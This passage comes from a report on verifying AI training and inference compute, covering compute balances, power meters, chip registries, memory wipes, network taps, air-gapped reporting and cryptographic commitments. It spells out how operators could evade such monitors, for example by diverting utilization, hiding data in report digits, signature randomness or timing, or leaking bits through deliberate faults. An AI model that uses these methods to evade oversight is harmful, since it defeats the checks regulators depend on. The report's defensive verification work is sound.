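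Open designs let outsiders inspect the part of the chip that holds the key. OpenTitan is an open-source design for a separate security chip, while Caliptra is a block that manufacturers can build into a larger processor. Gloria Z notes that some open designs are already in commercial products but fabrication and the supply chain remain opaque. A rival could study the whole design and still not know whether the factory followed it or kept a copy of the keys. She suggests that physically unclonable functions, which derive a chip's identity from tiny random differences in its manufacture, could remove the need for factory-made keys. The verifier would still have to record each chip's identity before the owner received it.

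For domestic regulation, chip signatures with frequent anchoring, sealed servers and random inspections seem good enough. The regulator can usually trust the manufacturer or compel it to cooperate. A company that wanted to falsify its reports would have to involve technicians, guards and managers, any of whom could tell the authorities. The developer's post makes a similar point about cloud companies, where a physical attack is hard to carry out without leaving traces or prompting someone to report it.

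A state controls the guards and can order its employees to keep quiet, so a treaty should not depend on any key staying secret. The main evidence should come from methods that would still work if every chip's key were public, such as re-running samples of the training on hardware both sides trust, measuring electric current with sensors that inspectors install, and tapping the network. Chip signatures would still help inspectors decide which servers to open, for example when a signed count disagrees with the power readings.

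## How can a verifier know that no chip and no hour is missing?

A chip's signed report can be accurate while another chip trains a secret model. Completeness, meaning that the reports leave out nothing significant, is harder to check than accuracy because the verifier has no transcript of a hidden run to test. It can pick a step of a declared run and repeat it, but for hidden runs it can only show that the prover had too little hardware and time left over to do one.

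Baker and colleagues split the whole task of verification into four subgoals:

| Subgoal | What the verifier must establish | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| 1.A | Declared uses are accurate | The prover reports a smaller model than he trained |
| 1.B | Declared uses follow the rule | The prover openly reports a model that lacks a required approval |
| 2.A | Declared clusters have no large undeclared uses | The prover trains in secret on chips that he says serve users |
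| 2.B | There are no large undeclared clusters | The prover builds a data center and tells nobody |

A prover who wants to cheat will choose the subgoal where he is least likely to be caught. If the verifier has a 99% chance of detecting three kinds of violation and a 30% chance of detecting the fourth, its chance of catching him is about 30%. The prover could also split a forbidden run evenly between declared and hidden chips, so Baker and colleagues suggest setting the threshold for each subgoal at half the overall limit. Some rules require fewer subgoals. For example, a cap on how many chips a state may own requires only subgoal 2.B, since it doesn't matter what the chips do.

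### Diverting one percent

Gloria Z shows how little computation has to go missing. Suppose an operator has 10,000 GPUs that each perform 10^15 FLOP per second, and diverts 1% of their capacity:

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.01 = 10^17 FLOP per second

10^24 / 10^17 = 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days

A treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) sets its strict threshold at 10^24 FLOP. Gloria Z's calculation assumes that the diverted chips run at peak speed, in which case 100 chips would reach the threshold in about 116 days. Gloria Z rounds this to 100 days and calls the calculation very rough. At 40% utilization, 100 chips would need about 289 days, and the operator would have to divert 250 chips to finish in 116. Meanwhile, the declarations could make every GPU look fully occupied with permitted work.

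### The compute balance

To find missing work, the verifier can compare what the chips could have done with what the prover says they did:

Unexplained FLOP = (N × h − I) × s × u − D

N is the number of chips, h the hours in the period, I the idle chip-hours, s the peak FLOP per chip-hour and u the utilization. D is the declared work, after the verifier has checked it.

Take the same 10,000 chips over 30 days. They have 10,000 × 720 = 7.2 million chip-hours, and power meters show that they were idle for 0.75 million of them. The prover declares 9 × 10^24 FLOP. At peak speed, which is 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP per chip-hour, the balance is:

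- Maximum possible: 2.59 × 10^25 FLOP
- Less idle time: 0.27 × 10^25
- Less declared work: 0.90 × 10^25
- Unexplained: 1.42 × 10^25

An honest operator would always fail a monthly test based on the chips' peak speed, because real workloads never reach it. The verifier has to decide what utilization the chips could have reached, and the test's result depends heavily on that choice.

| Assumed utilization | FLOP the active chips could perform | Unexplained FLOP |
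|---|---|---|
| 40% | 9.3 × 10^24 | 2.9 × 10^23 |
| 45% | 1.04 × 10^25 | 1.4 × 10^24 |
| 50% | 1.16 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^24 |
| 100% | 2.32 × 10^25 | 1.42 × 10^25 |

Each percentage point of utilization equals 2.3 × 10^23 FLOP a month. A verifier whose utilization estimate could be off by five points can therefore miss a hidden run of about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP in one month, or 1.4 × 10^25 in a year. Monitoring for longer doesn't help if the estimate is wrong in the same direction every month.

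The diverted 1% in Gloria Z's example equals one percentage point of utilization across the cluster. Utilization estimates are far less precise than that. Baker and colleagues report that utilization ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the workload, the hardware and the software. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model, throughput varied by 1–2% with the time of day, which at 40% utilization is a variation of 0.4 to 0.8 percentage points from that cause alone.

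If the verifier assumes high utilization, a cheat can hide less computation, but an honest operator who runs his chips inefficiently can't account for all the work they are assumed to have done. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could help such an operator improve his software, perhaps in return for payment, since the operator would save money on electricity. This would be awkward between rivals because it transfers technology.

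On-chip FLOP counters would replace the estimated utilization with a measured total, but that total would still not exactly match the compute expected for the declared training. During training, chips often repeat a calculation because that is quicker than fetching the stored result. The counter includes these repeated operations, but the usual estimate of 6 FLOP per weight per token does not. The verifier would have to either allow for a certain amount of repetition, which a cheat could claim without doing it, or forbid repetition and make training substantially less efficient.

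### Power meters

To complete the balance, the verifier needs a trustworthy figure for idle time. An electricity meter on the unit that powers each server can show when that server's chips were active. A few meters for the whole building would cost less, but the verifier would have to subtract the power used by cooling and other equipment, which adds error. Inspectors would also have to look for hidden cables and unmetered generators, and they could compare the metered power with the heat the cooling system removes.

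Converting power readings into a number of operations is harder. Kimpson, Baker and Graham's most favorable estimate of what an operator could hide from power readings is 5.9% of capacity, compared with Gloria Z's 1%. Baker and colleagues describe another way to hide work. Suppose the readings from one server fit either 100 units of workload A or 200 units of workload B, while those from a second server fit either 200 units of A or 100 of B. The prover runs the 200-unit option on each server but declares the 100-unit option. Each declaration matches the readings, but half of the work is undeclared. The verifier can counter this by rejecting declarations that divide the work this inefficiently, since an honest operator would have swapped the jobs.

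### Registries and inventories

The number of chips, N, comes from a registry. Inspectors visit the declared data centers, count the chips, and install cameras to make sure none leave. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centers, because few companies make the chips, while buildings are easier to hide and many small sites can train one model together. They think inspectors may have to monitor even relatively small data centers, since several groups of, say, 5,000 chips could take part in one large run.

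Inspectors can check a random sample of the registered chips instead of all of them. If they select 3,000 and find every one, they can be 95% confident that no more than 0.1% of the registered chips are missing. But the world has the equivalent of 15 million H100s, and 0.1% of that is 15,000. If somebody brought those together, they could perform 10^25 FLOP in 19 days at 40% utilization.

A sample from the registry also can't reveal chips that never entered it. To find those, inspectors would have to track chips from the factory to their destruction and compare the number made with the numbers registered and scrapped. Chips sold before the registry existed are the hardest to trace.

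People can also provide evidence of hidden clusters. Baker and colleagues propose that employees of AI companies and their suppliers regularly visit an office secured by the verifier. If everyone goes, a whistleblower's visit doesn't stand out. National intelligence agencies can search for hidden clusters without the prover's cooperation, though other states may find it hard to check the agencies' claims.

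### Memory challenges

A *memory challenge* tests whether a machine holds certain data at a certain moment. The verifier asks for the data at a few unpredictable positions and times the answers. Naci Cankaya's *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* (2026) gives typical delays: 70 to 200 nanoseconds for a server's own memory, one to two microseconds for memory in another server, and three to six microseconds for a very fast solid-state drive. An answer that takes too long suggests the data was stored somewhere else.

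If a server supposedly runs an approved model, the verifier can ask for some of the model's weights. Correct answers show that the approved model is present, but a smaller secret model might share the memory. To check for one, the verifier can fill the entire memory with random data and then ask for samples of it. If the prover has kept back 5% of the memory, 90 samples reveal it with 99% probability (1 − 0.95^90).

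Filling the memory also wipes any secret model stored there. If the verifier did this once a week to every chip in Gloria Z's example, the diverted 1% could perform only about 6 × 10^22 FLOP between wipes, or 6% of the threshold. This works only if the operator can't save the model elsewhere, so the verifier would also have to fill the servers' drives and watch the network. According to the system overview, filling the memory of a group of servers takes tens of minutes, and filling the drives takes hours. The drives would therefore account for most of the interruption, since half an hour a week for the memory is 0.3% of the time.

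Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a probe on the network can distinguish one server's memory from another's. Most earlier methods relied on a probe right beside the chip. The hardware engineering firm Amodo Design has begun experiments with wiping memory.

### Network taps

If every cable out of a group of chips has a network tap to copy its traffic, a secret second virtual machine can't communicate without leaving a record, whatever its attestation report contains. In Cankaya's design, capture and checking happen separately:

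1. A simple device hashes groups of data packets continuously, without interpreting them.
2. The hashes travel to the verifier over an optical fiber. A splitter sends the prover the same signal, so he can confirm that it contains only the correct hashes.
3. The prover keeps the original data, or a way to reproduce it, and records which hashes belong to which job.
4. Later, the verifier picks hashes at random and challenges the prover to produce the data behind them.
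5. The prover enters the data into a sealed computing room inside his own facility. The room contains at least three small clusters: one that the prover trusts, one that the verifier trusts and one that a third party trusts.
6. Each cluster checks the data against the hashes, repeats the declared computation and compares the result with the recorded output. It also checks whether the work followed the rule.
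7. A verdict leaves the room only if the clusters agree.

The two sides don't need a chip that they both trust. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a related design that applies the same principle to the tap itself, with processors from each side checking each other's hashes. An earlier version, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), presents the device specifically as a way to meet subgoal 2.A.

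Taps limit hidden work by making its results hard to get out, but they don't count operations. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* develops this limit into a measure. The better a permitted computation predicts the outgoing data, the less room remains for a secret message. A model with 10^11 weights, at eight bits each, contains 8 × 10^11 bits. Sending it out through a hidden channel would take 25 years at 1,000 bits per second, or nine days at a million bits per second. But an operator could leave the model inside and send out only its answers. At roughly 17 bits per token, 1,000 bits per second is enough for almost 60 tokens a second, so a slow channel prevents the removal of a large model more reliably than its secret use.

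The number of checks doesn't have to grow with the size of the data center. If 1% of the records are false, 300 random checks will find at least one with 95% probability. But a hidden training run that uses 1% of the computation may account for far less than 1% of the records, because the only data it sends across the tap might be the finished weights. If the weights make up 10^11 of the month's 10^15 bytes and the verifier samples the traffic evenly, 3,000 checks have a 26% chance of hitting them, and it would take 30,000 to reach 95%. The verifier could check large files more often, but the prover could disguise the weights as millions of short answers.

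Some inference can already be re-run exactly. Cankaya has reproduced the arithmetic of a small language model, Qwen3 4B, in software. He argues that the prover mainly has to record the hardware, the software, how the work was divided among chips, and how many requests the chips processed together. A critic commenting on the overview replied that training is much harder, because a single unpredictable component in the software prevents an exact match. Cankaya suggests starting with inference and relying on audits of finished models until methods for training are ready. For now, taps suit data centers that are supposed to do no training.

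Taps inside a training cluster must also handle far more traffic. At 100 gigabytes per second, one cable fills a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so the taps could store only random samples. Amodo has compared tapping technologies on signal loss, reliability and delay. It is still investigating whether simple optical splitters work on the fastest internal links, which carry 53 to 112 billion symbols per second. The answer will largely determine how soon anyone can tap those links at a reasonable cost.

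According to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, the firm is also building a pilot that combines taps and recomputation on a rack of Nvidia H200s. The developers of *Fides*, an open-source test version of an inference tap, report that Amodo counted only four of 17 necessary engineering projects as active. Capping the speed of the cables would be simpler than recording what they carry. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* describes experiments in which such caps affected training and inference differently, and reports that Amodo has a working prototype.

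### Faults or cheating?

When a re-run doesn't match the record, the cause may be a false declaration, a software bug or a faulty chip. Baker and colleagues cite studies that found memory error rates of up to one and up to thirty per billion device-hours. At the higher rate, 10,000 devices would produce about one error every five months. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect far more silent chip errors than that in a frontier training run, so the rate depends greatly on which errors one counts.

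Suppose honest equipment fails one check in 10,000, and the verifier makes 10,000 checks a day. It will see about 30 failures a month, give or take five or six. A prover who falsifies one record in 10,000 doubles that number, which the verifier would notice. Falsifying one in 100,000 adds only three failures, which look like chance. The error rate of honest equipment therefore sets a lower limit on the cheating that failure counts can reveal.

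That limit is low for exact re-runs but much higher if an AI model has to judge whether the work was permitted, as Cankaya proposes for some rules. If the model wrongly flags 1% of honest records, the verifier gets 100 false alarms a day. A commenter on the system overview warns that a cheater could hide among these false alarms as the verifier gets used to ignoring anomalies. Cankaya acknowledges the problem but does not settle how disputes would be resolved.

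Testing the equipment before an agreement starts would at least establish its normal error rate. Baker and colleagues then suggest escalating in steps, from a request for clarification to a focused investigation, more intrusive checks and, in extreme cases, a temporary shutdown. Arms control treaties have used permanent commissions of experts for the early steps. A focused investigation can often distinguish hardware faults from cheating, because a defective chip keeps producing errors when inspectors give it other work, whereas false records tend to cluster around whatever the prover wants to hide.

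### Taps or on-chip logging?

Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* estimates that taps at the edge of a data center would add less than 0.01% to its upfront cost, assuming total traffic is no more than about a hundred times the expected traffic from users. The taps also need protection against secret signals sent by radio, sound or power line. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* puts the materials for this protection at under 1% of the cluster's cost. Neither figure includes guards, inspectors or the sealed computing rooms, and nobody has yet run the complete system.

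On-chip logging needs less equipment in the building, but the chips must already have the features it requires. If those features are missing, or a rival state doesn't trust them, somebody has to replace the chips at great expense. Cankaya wants verification hardware that states could install within weeks or months, whereas new chips take years.

On-chip logging gives a much closer view than edge taps. It can record work that never leaves a server, and a FLOP counter removes most of the uncertainty about utilization. It also suits small, scattered sites where guarding every cable would be impractical. For a domestic regulator who trusts the manufacturer, it is probably the better choice. Rival states have more reason to begin with taps, because they can add them to existing chips and don't have to rely on anyone's signing keys. Both approaches still need the registry, because an undeclared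 chip has no tap on its cable and no verifier reading its log.

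## How can an offline or air-gapped cluster report its compute?

A registered chip with a reliable counter may still have no way to send its reports. An *air-gapped* cluster has no network connection to the outside world, so people carry data in and out on physical media such as discs, often after a security review. Hourly reports, remote challenges and hashes deposited with the verifier all depend on a connection, so the verifier needs another way to learn what such a cluster computed.

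*Securing Intelligence*, a paper sponsored by a US Air Force AI program, lists national defense, research laboratories and critical infrastructure as settings for air-gapped AI. O'Gara and colleagues note that many frontier developers are also considering air gaps to improve their cybersecurity. An air gap prevents thieves from copying a model's weights over an outside network.

Military use is growing. On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Nvidia, to deploy AI on its classified networks, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon reaches agreements with 7 leading AI companies* (2026). Oracle, which soon became the eighth, runs ten cloud regions for the US government and its customers, and its services extend to Top Secret work, as Edwards (2026) reports in *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment*.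 Classified clusters may soon train models as well as run them. The Decoder reported in March that the Pentagon was discussing secure environments where companies would train models on classified data, which models could previously only read.

The company that built a model may not hold the records of its use. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic's Claude reached classified networks through a 2024 deal with Palantir and Amazon Web Services, which ran the software platforms and cloud services. A reporting rule would therefore have to specify who is responsible for the chips' records.

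### Reporting by stored record

The operator of an isolated cluster can store the chips' reports and hand them over at intervals:

1. Before the cluster goes into service, an inspector records each chip's identity, public key and starting count.
2. Every hour, each chip signs a report with its running total and the hash of its previous report. It keeps the total and the latest hash in protected memory and writes the full report to the operator's ordinary disks.
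3. On export day, the operator copies the reports to a write-once disc. The site's security staff examine the disc and release it.
4. Away from the site, the verifier matches the chips' identities against the registry, checks the signatures and the hash chain, and subtracts each chip's last exported total from its new one.
5. The verifier sends back a disc with a fresh challenge and current lists of revoked keys and approved firmware.

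Each chip needs less than 100 bytes of protected memory for this, because its latest hash commits the operator to every earlier report. Hourly reports of one kilobyte from 10,000 chips add up to 7.2 gigabytes a month. If the verifier needs only the totals, the operator can export each chip's latest report, about 10 megabytes in all, and keep the rest for an inspector.

Shavit's design for weight snapshots allows for air-gapped sites, where each chip keeps its hashes in protected memory until an inspector reads them. At 0.1 snapshots a day and 32 bytes per hash, five years of hashes take up about 6 kilobytes.

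Shavit also warns that an owner might install the required firmware only shortly before an inspection. He proposes that chips attest remotely, at an earlier date, that they have updated, but an isolated chip can't do this. Stored reports can replace the remote attestation if each one includes the firmware version. The chain then shows when the version changed, and a chip that ran without the reporting firmware has no reports for that time.

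Petrie's licensing scheme needs less data from the site. The owner of an air-gapped cluster sends the regulator a list of the chips' identity numbers, by email in the simplest case, and the regulator returns a license for each chip. The numbers don't change, so the regulator can issue later licenses without receiving anything more from the site. But the list doesn't show what the chips did, or even whether they used up their earlier licenses. A regulator who wants that evidence has to ask for signed records too.

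Under this scheme, a chip that needs the regulator's reply at every start could stay idle after a crash until the next exchange of discs. Chips that can store spare licenses could restart sooner, but the spares would also let the operator compute more after the regulator stops issuing licenses.

### What the delay costs

Suppose an isolated cluster has 10,000 chips with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second. The operator exports records every I days, and the security review and the verifier's checks take another r days. An operator who starts a forbidden run just after an export can perform up to

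N × s × 86,400 × (I + r) FLOP

before the verifier has checked the next record. With r at ten days, the results are:

| Export interval | Days until the verifier knows | FLOP at peak speed | FLOP at 40% utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 40 | 3.5 × 10^25 | 1.4 × 10^25 |
| 14 days | 24 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 8.3 × 10^24 |
| 7 days | 17 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 5.9 × 10^24 |
| 1 day | 11 | 9.5 × 10^24 | 3.8 × 10^24 |

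With monthly exports, the operator could finish a 10^25 FLOP run at 40% utilization before the disc left the building. Daily exports have limited benefit because the review takes much longer than a day. Cutting the review from ten days to two would save more time than moving from weekly to daily exports.

A license can cap the total, but the regulator has to allow each chip 40 days of use so that an honest operator's chips keep running until the verifier has checked the next export. With that allowance, the cluster can perform up to 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP, the same as in the table. If no export ever arrives, the license stops the chips, which could otherwise run indefinitely.

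To keep the cluster below 10^25 FLOP over those 40 days, the regulator would have to allow each chip no more than 10^21 FLOP. If the license counts clock cycles, and the chip runs at 2 billion per second, the license would allow 2 × 10^15 cycles and the chip would have to stand idle for 28 of the 40 days. O'Gara and colleagues list license size as an open question for similar reasons, since smaller licenses must be renewed more often.

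A license for a fixed number of FLOP would suit an isolated cluster that mostly generates text. At 5% utilization, the 10,000 chips perform about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP in 40 days, so an allowance of 2 × 10^24 would keep the service running for that long. Even if the operator secretly used every allowance for training, it would take five to reach 10^25 FLOP. Such a license depends on a trustworthy FLOP meter, which no chip yet has.

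### Old challenges and old lists

Isolation also makes it harder to date the reports. A challenge that arrives on a monthly disc shows only that the chip signed the reports that follow it after the verifier wrote the disc. The hash chain gives the order of the reports, but their exact times depend on the chip's own clock. Someone who copies a chip's key can also rewrite up to a month of reports, back to the last export, unless the chip uses forward-secure logging.

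Reference data inside the site goes out of date too. Servers that check each other's certificates need a list of revoked keys, and software that checks firmware needs a list of approved versions. If a manufacturer revokes a stolen key the day after the monthly disc arrives, equipment at the site will accept that key for about another month. Software using an old firmware list will still approve a version with a known flaw and reject a machine that has installed the fix.

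The verifier works away from the site, so it can use current lists for its own checks. It must also keep older firmware values to check reports from before an update. Because fixes reach an isolated site late, the verifier must either allow a longer grace period for vulnerable firmware or require the site to stop work until the next disc arrives.

### Links, visits and devices inside

A one-way link, or *data diode*, can keep revocation lists current. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes one for sending the verifier's challenges into a sealed computing room. Only the sender has a laser and only the receiver has a light sensor, and the prover can tap the fiber to confirm that nothing travels back. The same kind of link could bring an isolated cluster hourly challenges, revocation lists and licenses. Hourly challenges would establish the earliest time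 a chip could have signed each report, but the verifier would still have to wait for the export to see the reports.

A link that only sends data out would deliver reports promptly without letting hackers send commands in. However, it could also leak secrets, so a classified site has more reason to refuse it than a link that only brings data in.

Inspectors can collect records in person. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) lists checking a data center's total computing power and examining transcripts of large training runs among inspectors' tasks, and also suggests continuous monitoring of some facilities. The operator could instead send a sample of chips to a neutral site, as Shavit suggests, and the sample could be small. If a forbidden run used half the cluster's chips and left a record on each of them, a random sample of seven chips would include at least one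 with a record with 99% probability (1 − 0.5^7).

Removing the storage drives may not be enough to let a chip leave a classified site. The chip's own protected memory holds the evidence, the owner can't erase it, and security staff may refuse to release any memory that has been inside the facility. An on-site inspection room would avoid moving the chip, but the site would have to admit foreign inspectors.

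A verifier's device inside the facility could challenge the chips every hour without any outside connection. The system overview leaves open whether the verifier's equipment should sit inside the prover's facility or close to it. To enforce a limit, an inspector could also load the device with a month's supply of one-day licenses, which it would issue only while the chips' reports were in order. A chip that failed a check would stop within a day, without any message leaving the building. The device should contain signed licenses rather than the regulator's signing key, so that a thief could gain at most a month of use.

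The device would be in the operator's own building, so it would need seals, cameras or guards from both sides. The operator would also need assurance that the device wasn't secretly transmitting. Baker and colleagues recommend extensively vetting and constraining monitoring devices to protect sensitive information.

### Can the reports carry secrets?

Security staff can object that any channel out of the site could carry secrets, for example if a compromised chip hid them in its reports. The risk depends partly on the size of the export. A model with 10^11 weights, at one byte each, takes up 100 gigabytes. If hidden data filled the whole 7.2-gigabyte monthly export, the chip could leak the model in 14 months. With the 10-megabyte export, it would take more than 800 years. The smaller export may be safe enough for a company that wants to protect its weights, but not for an intelligence agency,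 because 10 megabytes can hold thousands of pages of text.

An isolated site could report its compute in a small, fixed format that both sides can read and the site can check before release. *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* (2025) describes records that each contain a set number of hashes and a signature and are linked in a hash chain. Anyone with the underlying data can recalculate each hash and reject a record that doesn't match. The operator's staff could do this before the disc left the site.

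A chip can still hide data in a fixed-length report if it controls what goes into a field. The last 12 digits of a cycle count can hide about 40 bits, or 50 kilobytes across 10,000 chips. Rounding each count to the nearest trillion cycles removes those digits but reduces the precision to about eight minutes. The system overview leaves timestamps out of its network taps' output for the same reason, and has each side record when the hashes arrive. Many signature methods also use a random number, in which a malicious chip could hide data, so the format should use a method that allows only one valid signature for each message.

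If the reports leave over a fiber, their timing and the light itself could carry a hidden signal. In the system overview, the prover's equipment converts the light into an electrical signal and sends it out again in batches or at random times. Cankaya and colleagues' network-tap design includes a gateway that similarly removes hidden signals from outgoing traffic.

Deliberate errors are harder to remove. A device can leak a bit by producing a wrong result that blocks a disclosure, so the system overview suggests an agreed limit on faults. It counts each fault as one bit, but the leak is larger if the verifier can see which disclosures failed. If ten of 1,000 disclosures fail each month, the choice of which ten fail can convey about 78 bits a month, so a 256-bit encryption key could leak within four months.

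Even a report that leaks nothing else reveals the cluster's total compute, and a rival could infer from a sudden rise at a military cluster that something is under way. Such a site might agree to disclose only whether it stayed within the limit.

### What proposals exempt

Existing law tends to exempt military work. The EU's AI Act doesn't apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. Most verification proposals limit their scope by other criteria. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), for example, would limit inspections to the largest clusters and design them to protect trade secrets. It notes that Soviet objections to on-site inspections blocked arms control agreements during the Cold War, and that the International Atomic Energy Agency didn't agree on its inspection model until thirteen years after its founding.

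*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests that small clusters with little bandwidth to the outside might not have to show in detail what they are computing. An air-gapped cluster meets the bandwidth condition but may not be small. Limited bandwidth prevents separate clusters from training a model together, but an air-gapped cluster of 10,000 chips can train one without any outside connection.

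O'Gara and colleagues think hardware monitoring would presumably have to cover government and military chips too, although information about those chips is especially sensitive. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* instead describes monitoring that would cover only military AI development and track how much compute each country used for it.

Arms control offers some precedent for access to secret sites. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* notes that inspectors have counted warheads on deployed missiles and nuclear weapons on bombers in a limited number of highly structured visits. Inspectors could count chips in a similar way, but checking what those chips computed is more intrusive. War on the Rocks points out that one cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programs, so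 an exemption for its military work could shield everything else on it from inspection.

A state could ask for a fixed number of exempt chips instead. To keep those chips from reaching 10^25 FLOP in a year at full speed, the quota would be 10^25 / (10^15 × 3.15 × 10^7), or about 317 of the chips in the example. With a threshold of 2.5 × 10^26 and Blackwell chips 2.5 times as fast, the quota would be about 3,200. A military that wanted an isolated cluster of 10,000 chips would have to accept some form of stored record, unless its rivals accepted that the cluster could exceed the limit undetected.

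## How can compute be reported without exposing trade secrets?

A record detailed enough to convince a rival may also help that rival compete. Ansari describes evidence and confidentiality as competing requirements that any verification mechanism must satisfy together. Baker and colleagues list company secrets, state secrets and personal data among the information that needs protecting, and note that avoiding leaks has historically been politically crucial for international verification.

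### What a log reveals

| Entry in a workload log | What a competitor could infer |
|---|---|
| FLOP per training step | The model's size, given a guess at the tokens per step |
| Start, end and restarts of each run | The training schedule and the likely date of a release |
| Hashes of training documents | Whether the developer used a certain book, since anyone with the same file can calculate its hash |
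| Requests answered per hour | How busy the service is and, with other clues, who its customers are |
| FLOP and chip-hours per job | How efficiently the cluster runs |

Reporting only a run's total compute reveals much less than also reporting the compute per training step. A total of 10^25 FLOP could have trained 10^11 weights on 1.7 × 10^13 tokens, or 4 × 10^11 weights on 4.2 × 10^12 tokens, among many other combinations. But suppose the log also states that each step took 3.84 × 10^19 FLOP. Training takes about 6 FLOP per weight per token, so dividing by 6 gives the number of weights multiplied by the tokens per step, which is 6.4 × 10^18. A competitor who guesses 16 million tokens per step can then estimate that the model has 4 × 10^11 weights.

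Compute totals reveal more when they are reported more often. Weekly totals show when a large run began and ended, which can't be seen in a yearly total. They also let anyone who knows the number of chips and their peak speed calculate utilization each week. Ten thousand chips with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second each can perform at most 6.05 × 10^24 FLOP in a week, so a weekly total of 2.42 × 10^24 FLOP means 40% utilization.

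To check a limit on training compute, a verifier needs only a total it can trust. But *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* argues that totals are too coarse for checking many other rules, such as one that allows only approved models. For those rules, a person or an automated system has to examine the details of the computation.

### Salted commitments

A prover can fix a number now and reveal it later by publishing its hash as a commitment. However, the hash does not hide a number that is easy to guess. If the prover states totals to four significant digits, there are only 18,000 possible values between 10^24 and 10^26. An ordinary laptop can hash them all in less than a second and find the one that matches.

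The remedy is to add a *salt*, a long random number, before hashing:

c = H(total ‖ salt)

With a 256-bit salt, a competitor would have to try 2^256 salts for every possible total. To open the commitment, the prover reveals the total and the salt, and the verifier recalculates the hash. The prover can't claim a different total later, because he would have to find another total and salt with the same hash. Salts also protect the hashes of training documents.

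An operator who calculates the salted commitment can still commit to a false total, so the chip's meter should calculate and sign the commitment, then give the operator the salt.

### Opening one week

The Merkle trees used in training proofs can also let a prover open one week's record and keep the others closed. With four weekly records, the prover first hashes each record with its own salt:

L_1 = H(week 1 ‖ salt 1), and likewise L_2, L_3 and L_4

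He then hashes the results in pairs:

A = H(L_1 ‖ L_2), B = H(L_3 ‖ L_4), root = H(A ‖ B)

The prover publishes the root, and the verifier later asks for week 3. The prover hands over that week's record and salt, along with L_4 and A. The verifier uses these to calculate L_3, then B, then the root, and checks that this root matches the published one. The prover doesn't reveal the other three records. Each record needs its own salt because the verifier holds L_4 and could otherwise test guesses of week 4's total against it.

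A year of hourly records has 8,760 entries, and opening one takes 14 hashes, or 448 bytes.

The prover can also label hashes without revealing the data behind them. In the system overview, the prover may write a private manifest that contains the details and a public one that only labels the hashes, for example as part of an answer to a user or a file download. The verifier can test a sample of the labels later, so it doesn't have to take them on trust.

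### Proving that a total is below a limit

Opening a record reveals everything in it, whereas a *range proof* shows only that a committed number lies within certain bounds. It uses a kind of commitment that anyone can add up, so the verifier can combine commitments to several numbers into a commitment to their sum without learning any of the numbers.

Suppose the limit is 10^25 FLOP, or 100 units of 10^23, and the prover used 20, 25, 22 and 20 units in four weeks. The verifier combines the four commitments into one for the total, which is 87, though the verifier doesn't know that. The prover now has to show that 100 minus the total isn't negative:

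1. He writes the difference, 13, in binary with seven digits: 0001101.
2. He commits to each digit separately.
3. He proves that each of these commitments contains a 0 or a 1.
4. He proves that the digits together make up the difference between 100 and the committed total.

Seven binary digits can express only the numbers from 0 to 127, so the difference can't be negative and the total can't exceed 100. If the prover had used 105 units, the difference would be −5, and no choice of digits would satisfy the last step. An ordinary computer can produce this proof in well under a second, because the proof concerns one number, not the training itself.

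*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes guarantee processors that would combine detailed claims from many devices into a statement that a model took less than a certain number of FLOP, without revealing the exact figure. The zero-knowledge training protocol of Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues reveals more, because its running FLOP counter is public. A competitor could use two readings and the number of steps between them to calculate the work per step, and then estimate the model's size. The protocol could probably keep the counter hidden and add a range proof to show that the total falls within a given range.

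Even range proofs can reveal the exact total if the verifier can choose the limits. The verifier could ask whether the total is below 50 units, then 75 if the answer is no, then 88 if it is no again, roughly halving the possibilities each time. Seven answers would reveal any whole-number total between 1 and 100. An agreement therefore has to fix the limits in advance.

### Examining the details in a closed room

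To check compliance with rules about models or data, machines can examine the prover's records in a place the records can't leave. Shavit proposed an air-gapped "trusted cluster" for this in 2023. The prover first hands over only hashes of the training transcripts, and later loads the transcripts into the cluster. The cluster checks them against the hashes, repeats parts of the training and tests whether the run followed the rules. The verifier learns the results without seeing the data.

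Shavit's cluster consists of chips that both sides trust, and rival states may never agree on such chips. The system overview instead uses the sealed room described earlier for checking network taps. Each side relies on its own cluster in the room, and nothing leaves unless the clusters agree. The prover receives a copy of the outgoing signal to confirm that it contains only the agreed answer. If the records pass, that answer may be only a list of the hashes checked. If they fail, it may identify the hashes of the suspicious data.

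A party that doesn't trust any fast AI chip can still use one to repeat a computation. A small, simple device gives the chip the inputs but withholds the result the prover claimed, then compares the two results itself. The chip can't fake a match without access to the claimed result.

Nuclear inspectors have used similar arrangements. CIVET and TRIS analyze radiation measurements from warheads, whose details are secret, and CIVET gives inspectors only a yes-or-no conclusion. The computing in an AI audit is far more complicated, though. According to the system overview, nuclear researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics both sides could trust and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. The separate clusters are meant to make such electronics unnecessary.

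Checking some rules requires judgment, such as whether a model's answers helped someone carry out a fraud. An AI model on site could read the records, but its written opinion could contain secrets. A protocol called Agentic Witnessing allows an AI auditor only four replies (true, false, unsure and error), so each reply conveys at most two bits. Even one bit can reveal a secret if the question is "Is this company a customer?", so both sides have to approve the programs before they run.

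### Faults as a way to leak

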